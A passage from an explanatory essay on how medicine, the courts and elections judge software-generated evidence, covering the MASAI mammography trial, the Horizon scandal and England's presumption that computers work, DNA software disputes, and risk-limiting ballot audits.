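Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that if a doctor can't say why a system recommends a treatment, her patient can't weigh the reasons against what he cares about. For example, a system might rank a harsh treatment first because it adds two months of life, when the patient would rather spend his remaining time at home.

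London is right that a hospital should buy tools based on trial results, since no explanation can replace a trial. Doctors using a tool then need to know whether a patient resembles the people in the trial and what the tool was designed to do. This is much less than a full account of how the model works, and a developer can usually provide it even for an opaque system.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

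Mammography offers some of the best evidence that an opaque system can be useful. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the ordinary kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet*:

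| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI also reduced the number of readings by about 44%. The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance, so the trial shows that screening with AI did not miss meaningfully more cancers than the ordinary method, but not that it missed fewer. Some of the extra cancers it found may never have caused harm. The trial tested the AI together with radiologists, who still read every scan, so it is not evidence for letting the AI work alone.

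A health service can decide to adopt the system based on these figures without knowing how it scores a scan. But one of the 82 women whose cancer appeared later may ask whether someone should have seen it on her scan. She will learn far more from another radiologist who reads the old scan without knowing the outcome than from the trial or a re-run.

### The presumption that a computer works

Criminal courts decide about one person, usually without evidence comparable to a medical trial of 106,000 people. In England and Wales, they presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this rule in simple terms as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

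Until 2000 the law was nearly the opposite. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to use a computer's record as evidence had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or came from someone entering wrong data.

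The presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. Otherwise, the court can accept the output without an explanation or a re-run.

### What the Horizon cases showed

Horizon is an accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

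In a case brought by Alan Bates and hundreds of other subpostmasters, the High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

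A hypothetical example shows how such a fault could go undetected despite checks. A branch starts the day with £10,000, takes in £2,000 and pays out £3,000, so the till correctly holds £9,000. But the software records the £2,000 twice and expects £11,000, so the subpostmaster appears to have lost or stolen £2,000.

An auditor who adds up the stored entries again will get £11,000 every time. An explanation based on the same entries will list two payments of £2,000. The subpostmaster may recognise this as a mistake, but to prove it she needs something that Horizon didn't produce, such as a customer's receipt or bank statement, or the supplier's own list of known bugs. Horizon's bugs were hard to see and didn't depend on anyone typing in something wrong, which is the kind of error the Law Commission had thought rare.

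The subpostmasters could in theory have rebutted the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office, which was prosecuting them, held much of the evidence they needed. A defendant who couldn't get the records couldn't raise a doubt about Horizon, so the prosecution had no duty to prove that it worked.

When the government opened its review, the Ministry of Justice blamed the injustices on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence rather than on the presumption, and warned that no change to it could stop someone from misleading a court. That is true, but the Post Office would have found it harder to keep quiet about Horizon's bugs if it had needed to prove in each case that the system was reliable. Even section 69 might not have been enough, since a witness could have assured the court, sincerely or not, that Horizon was working.

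The problem predates Horizon. In March 2026, Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords about Capture, an older program that branches ran from floppy disks. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records his complaint that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although the government had agreed to pay compensation. The woman convicted in that case had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting.

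### Attempts to change the presumption

The government consulted on the presumption from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to bring back section 69. In March she proposed a more flexible rule, under which courts would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments.

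Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, supported her. Parallel Parliament reports his impression that the minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. He also listed examples from a letter she had sent him: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authenticating evidence. He observed that criminal justice in those countries had not come to a halt.

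In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules couldn't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, new rules could make prosecutors disclose more about a system but couldn't abolish the presumption.

Reformers also have to decide which evidence to cover. If Parliament restored section 69 unchanged, the section might apply to every text message and email, which would slow down many prosecutions. The Ministry of Justice would therefore cover what software generates, such as accounts and automated fraud reports, and leave out what a device merely records, such as photographs. It puts breathalyser readings in the second group, which is questionable because a breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor's output.

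AI makes both the old rule and the new one harder to apply. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, argued in its response to the consultation that section 69 and the presumption are both outdated for probabilistic systems. A face-matching program that gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence may be operating as its designers intended, so a court learns little from being told that it was "working properly".

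In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch would make their case without access to the system that produced the evidence. Moving the burden of proof would help, but a defendant also needs the records and an expert who can read them.

### The proposed US rule on machine-generated evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party could avoid this requirement by presenting a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert, but would exempt simple scientific instruments.

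The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules, researched AI evidence for three years before its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). The public could comment on Rule 707 until 16 February 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rule was still a proposal when the committee reviewed it on 7 May, at a meeting that its chair, Furman (2026), describes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The Supreme Court must send a new rule to Congress by 1 May of the year it takes effect, so Rule 707 can't be in force before December 2027.

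The comments were divided. NACDL (2026), the association of US criminal defence lawyers, welcomed the committee's interest but urged it to pause, because the technology is changing fast and people's liberty is at stake. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts already allow this. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that she also suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead of "machine-generated evidence".

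The rule would require the party offering the evidence to show that the method was reliable, a heavier burden than the English presumption imposes. But a judge could accept the software maker's own studies as sufficient. Whether the defence may examine the software for itself is a separate question.

### A dispute over DNA software

New Jersey's appeals court faced that question in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case. Samples from crime scenes often contain DNA from several people, and human analysts may not be able to separate them. The prosecution used a program called TrueAllele, which estimates a *likelihood ratio*:

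likelihood ratio = P(this mixture if the suspect contributed) / P(this mixture if a stranger did)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the mixture is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect's DNA is in it as if it is not. The ratio depends on the program's assumptions, such as how often small amounts of DNA go undetected.

The defence asked for the source code. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, regarded the code as a trade secret and offered only a tightly restricted inspection. The company and the prosecution argued that published studies had already shown that the program was reliable. The code had about 170,000 lines, and by one estimate in the case, a person would need eight and a half years to read it all.

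The court required the prosecution to provide access to the code and related documents, under an order protecting the company's secrets. It reasoned that the defence couldn't properly challenge a new kind of software without examining it independently. Other DNA programs had contained mistakes. In Queensland, for instance, a coding error in a rival program, STRmix, had affected 60 cases.

An expert can read the code to check whether the program does what its makers claim, and can measure how often it is wrong by running it on mixtures made from known people's DNA. Real cases can't be used to measure this because the true contributors are unknown. The results apply only to mixtures similar to those tested. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) that the evidence then supported such programs for mixtures of up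 to three people, as long as the person in question had contributed at least 20% of the DNA.

Running TrueAllele on the same sample again would have added little. It uses random sampling, so the ratio varies slightly from run to run, and a similar result shows only that the calculation is stable. Running a different program is a better check. The same council reported that in a New York murder case, TrueAllele and STRmix had differed on whether one mixture contained the defendant's DNA. The disagreement didn't show which program was right, but the defence in a criminal trial may need only to raise a reasonable doubt.

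### Why elections need software independence

An election can't rely on explanations of how the voting software works. Ballots are secret, so nobody can ask each voter whether the machine recorded her choice, and a losing candidate has no reason to be satisfied by an explanation.

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems*, proposed a different standard. A voting system is *software-independent* if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. The software may still contain bugs or malicious code, but if it gives the election to the wrong candidate, there must be evidence that people could use to discover the error.

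Paper ballots that voters mark themselves can provide this evidence, but a touchscreen that stores votes only in its own memory can't, because if something alters those votes, there is no other record to check them against.

Running paper ballots through the same scanners again can catch a batch that someone forgot to count, but it repeats a fault in the software, as Horizon repeated its double entry. If a scanner misreads every tenth vote for Garcia as a vote for Hall, it will probably do so again, and the second total will match the first. Scanners from another manufacturer would be a better check, unless officials loaded both sets with the same wrong description of the ballot.

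In 2019, voting machines in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, reported 164 votes for Abe Kassis, a candidate for judge, out of about 55,000 ballots. Officials counted the paper backups overnight and found that he had won by 26,142 votes to 25,137, as Corasaniti (2019) reported in *The New York Times*. The first total was obviously wrong. If the machines had given him 24,000 votes, the count would have looked normal and the wrong candidate might have taken office. Officials therefore need to check the paper ballots even when the machine totals look plausible.

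### Auditing a 55–45 result

Counting every ballot by hand is slow, so a *risk-limiting audit* has people examine a random sample of paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot, and the hand count replaces the machine's result. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that, if the reported winner is wrong, the audit will stop early and confirm that winner. Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

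To illustrate BRAVO, a standard method by Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), suppose the machines report 55% for Garcia and 45% for Hall, and the risk limit is 5%.

1. Officials start with a score of 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random from all those cast and read it by eye.
3. If it is for Garcia, they multiply the score by 0.55 / 0.5 = 1.1. If it is for Hall, they multiply it by 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.
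4. They stop and confirm Garcia's win if the score reaches 1 / 0.05 = 20. Otherwise they draw another ballot.

The score measures how much better the ballots fit the reported result than they fit a tie. After 600 ballots, it might look like this:

| Garcia | Hall | Score | What officials do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 270 | 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ = 20.2 | Confirm the result |
| 324 | 276 | 6.1 | Keep drawing |
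| 300 | 300 | 0.05 | Keep drawing, and probably count everything |

If the election was really a tie, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If Hall really won, it tends to shrink. In both cases, a theorem about this kind of betting score guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the audit continues. The guarantee holds whatever made the machines wrong, including a bug, a hacker or a careless official.

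The average number of ballots needed when the reported shares w and l are correct, and the risk limit is α, is approximately

[ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2w)] / [w ln(2w) + l ln(2l)]

For 55–45 and a 5% risk limit, this gives (2.996 + 0.048) / 0.00501, or about 608 ballots. Some audits will finish much sooner and others will need many more. The number of votes cast hardly matters, so about 600 ballots are enough on average for a town of 20,000 voters or a state of 5 million. The margin matters enormously:

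| Reported result | Average sample at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 60–40 | About 150 |
| 55–45 | About 600 |
| 52–48 | About 3,800 |
| 51–49 | About 15,000 |

Officials need to check far fewer ballots if the machine records how it read each one and they can match that record to the paper. At the same margin and risk limit, about 60 ballots are enough if they find no discrepancies. Each ballot then tests the machine's reading directly, whereas in BRAVO a vote for Hall counts as evidence against Garcia's win even if the machine read it correctly.

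The 5% means that if the machine count gave the wrong winner, officials have at least a 95% chance of finding and correcting the error. People easily misread it as meaning that the result is 95% likely to be right after the audit. Officials may also confirm the right winner without noticing that the totals are slightly off.

### When the paper can't be trusted

The audit compares the machine count with the paper ballots, so it is reliable only if the paper ballots are. If someone adds or removes ballots before officials draw the sample, the officials can follow every step and still confirm the wrong winner. To guard against this, they need seals, storage records and a count of how many people voted. The audit also doesn't check whether those people were entitled to vote.

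A machine-printed ballot is weaker evidence than a hand-marked one. Some polling places use touchscreens that print a completed ballot for the voter to check. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) had 241 people vote in a mock election on machines that secretly changed one choice on each printout. Without prompting, 40% looked at their printed ballots, and only 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. People did better with some reminders, such as a written list of their choices to compare with the printout. If most voters don't check their ballots, a hand count repeats the machine's error.

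The table compares what each field accepts as evidence:

| Field | Explanation | Re-run | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (US) | Can replace FDA review of some non-urgent software if the clinician can check the basis for its advice | Shows stability, but doesn't justify a diagnosis | Trials show whether a tool works, and another test or doctor checks the individual patient |
| Criminal evidence (England and Wales; US) | English courts presume the computer worked, while US courts test an expert's methods | Not generally required, and repeats any fault in the stored data or the program | Other records, a review of the code or a second program can raise a doubt, if the defence gets access |
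| Elections with risk-limiting audits | Not accepted as proof of who won | Re-scanning on the same machines is not enough | Required: people read randomly chosen paper ballots, and count them all if necessary |
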